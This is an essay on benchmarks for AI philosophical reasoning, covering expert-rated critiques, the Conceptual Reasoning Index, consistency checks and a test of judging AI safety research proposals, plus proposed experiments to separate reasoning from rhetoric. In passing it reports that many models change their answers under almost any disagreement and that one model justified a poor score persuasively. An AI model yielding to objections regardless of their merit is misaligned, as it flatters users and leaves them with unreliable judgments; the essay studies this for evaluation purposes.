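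One of the texts is an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to the first critique, the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if nobody ought to do anything. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The experts gave this critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

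Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It summarised the position, explained its score on every scale and called the objection devastating. Anyone checking only whether the model had given reasons for its scores would have passed this evaluation.

To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compared its ranking of two critiques of the same text with an expert's. If the expert gave them scores of *x* and *y*, with *x* the higher, the model's penalty is

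- *x* − *y* if it prefers the worse critique,
- (*x* − *y*) ÷ 2 if it rates them equally, and
- 0 if it prefers the better one.

The penalty for preferring the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument to the good one is about 1, but the penalty for ranking a critique that scored 0.43 above one that scored 0.45 is only 0.02. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model tested.

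Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models, where one model in each pair did extra "thinking" before it replied. The thinking model did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. They suspect that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it does not carry over to philosophy. But a model without it could still reason in its reply, as Claude Opus 4 did, so the comparison tests the value of additional reasoning rather than of giving reasons at all. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

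The ratings depend on a few experts, so the researchers checked how well those experts agreed. Four to six of them independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Afterward, their ratings were within 0.3 of each other on nearly all the critiques where they had disagreed widely. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

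Three large disagreements remained. One was about how compelling an imagined example was, which is also the weakest point of the justified answer about Anna. The raters worked together, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less.

### More recent scores

Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three tests into a score from 0 to 100. The first test counts for 60 per cent of the score and is a larger version of the rated arguments, with 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score on this test is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal model would score only about 85.

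The second test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and counts for 20 per cent. It is the closest of the three to a test of fit. If a model gives a 60 per cent probability that Anna survives as a copy, for example, a separate instance of the same model should not give 70 per cent to the claim that she survives and that memory is what makes her the same person, because two claims cannot be more probable together than either is alone. The researchers had a model generate almost 14,000 constraints like this one, and used only the 567 they checked themselves.

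The third test has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve accurate predictions of a model's behaviour, or interactions with copies of it. These ask what a model should do, not whether anyone survives being copied. It also counts for 20 per cent. An ideal model would therefore score about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, 73.6. Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Models answered almost all the multiple-choice questions correctly (98 per cent for Claude Fable 5), but still scored well below the maximum on rating arguments and on consistency.

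A model can give consistent probabilities and still use a concept inconsistently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing for this by having a model produce something that uses a concept and then evaluate it. For instance, a developer could have a system invent a case in which someone survives without her body, then ask it in a new conversation whether that person survived.

These tests are most useful for choosing a model to check other models' answers. The checker needs to distinguish strong objections from ones that only sound strong, and to notice when an answer addresses only a weak version of an objection. A model that scores well at judging other people's arguments may not apply that skill to its own.

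### Judging research proposals

Models have done much worse at another task that has no agreed method for finding the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. This requires judgment about what is important and what is likely to work, though it is not a test of philosophy because the proposals were for experiments.

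The researchers' own preferences at first matched those of other researchers 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgments in which they reported strong confidence, but did not improve across all judgments. Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that experts agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time.

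Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, which, with so few pairs, is only narrowly better than chance. The other models' agreement rates were all within the range that guessing could produce.

Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48 per cent at the lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at the highest. This is evidence of better reasoning, not just better rhetoric, because the score depended only on which proposal it chose and not on its explanation. But it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

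The models also showed an order effect. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to score worse.

### Separating reasoning from rhetoric

None of these studies compares philosophical answers from the same system with and without the full duty to give reasons. Researchers could make that comparison by combining four tests. They have already run versions of these tests on other material.

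| Test | Versions already run | Proposal for philosophical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order of the cases | Schwitzgebel and Cushman with philosophers, Baig and colleagues with models judging research proposals | Ask about Anna's cases in every order, with and without the duty |
| Refute a cited reason | Rastogi with small models choosing between films | Give the system strong and weak critiques of its own reasons |
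| Defend opposite conclusions | Kirchner and colleagues with correct and wrong mathematical solutions | Have the system argue that Anna survives and that she does not |
| Grade the bare conclusion | Baig and colleagues with research proposals | Show experts the answers without the reasons |

The order test resembles Liu's experiment with the bribe. If the duty to give reasons helps, the order of the cases should influence the system's verdicts less when it has to justify them. But a system could also pass the test by giving the same answer whatever it reads. Liu dealt with this by adding a fact that ought to matter, the waiter's earlier conviction. In Anna's case, the researcher could add a second copy, which should change the answer of any system that relies on her memories alone.

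To test a cited reason, a researcher can present an objection to it and ask the question again. Many models give way to almost any disagreement, so a change of answer proves little by itself. The researcher should therefore use some critiques that experts consider strong and some that they consider weak. Let *s* be the share of answers that change after a strong critique, and *w* the share that change after a weak one. The useful figure is

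*s* − *w*.

If 60 per cent of answers change after strong critiques and 20 per cent after weak ones, the difference is 40 percentage points. This difference is close to zero for a system that never changes its answer and for one that always does. The system should also list beforehand which of its reasons it could give up without changing its conclusion, because it may be right to keep a conclusion that another good reason supports.

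The third test asks whether the quality of an opinion tells a reader anything about its conclusion. Suppose graders approve a share *g* of the opinions that a system writes for correct conclusions and a share *b* of those it writes for wrong ones. When a reader learns that the graders approved an opinion, the odds that its conclusion is correct become

odds beforehand × *g* ÷ *b*.

If *g* is 90 per cent and *b* is 30 per cent, even odds become three to one. If both are 90 per cent, the odds do not change. In philosophy the graders do not know which conclusions are correct, but they can still detect the second case. If they approve of both opinions on almost every question, *g* and *b* must both be high, and their approval is almost no evidence for either conclusion. Two good opinions about Anna may also mean that the question is hard. In that case the system should become less confident after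 writing them, as Liu's judges did after writing reasons for both verdicts.

For the last test, experts would see only the conclusions, without knowing which came from a system that had to give reasons. This prevents good prose from influencing them directly. But they would have to judge conclusions, which Cooper and colleagues consider harder than judging an argument, and an expert who believes that people cannot survive without their bodies will mark down every yes about Anna. Researchers could reduce this problem by breaking the question into smaller claims on which experts with different views agree, such as that two copies cannot both be Anna. They would also need to vary the order in which experts see the claims, since training does not seem to protect philosophers from order effects.
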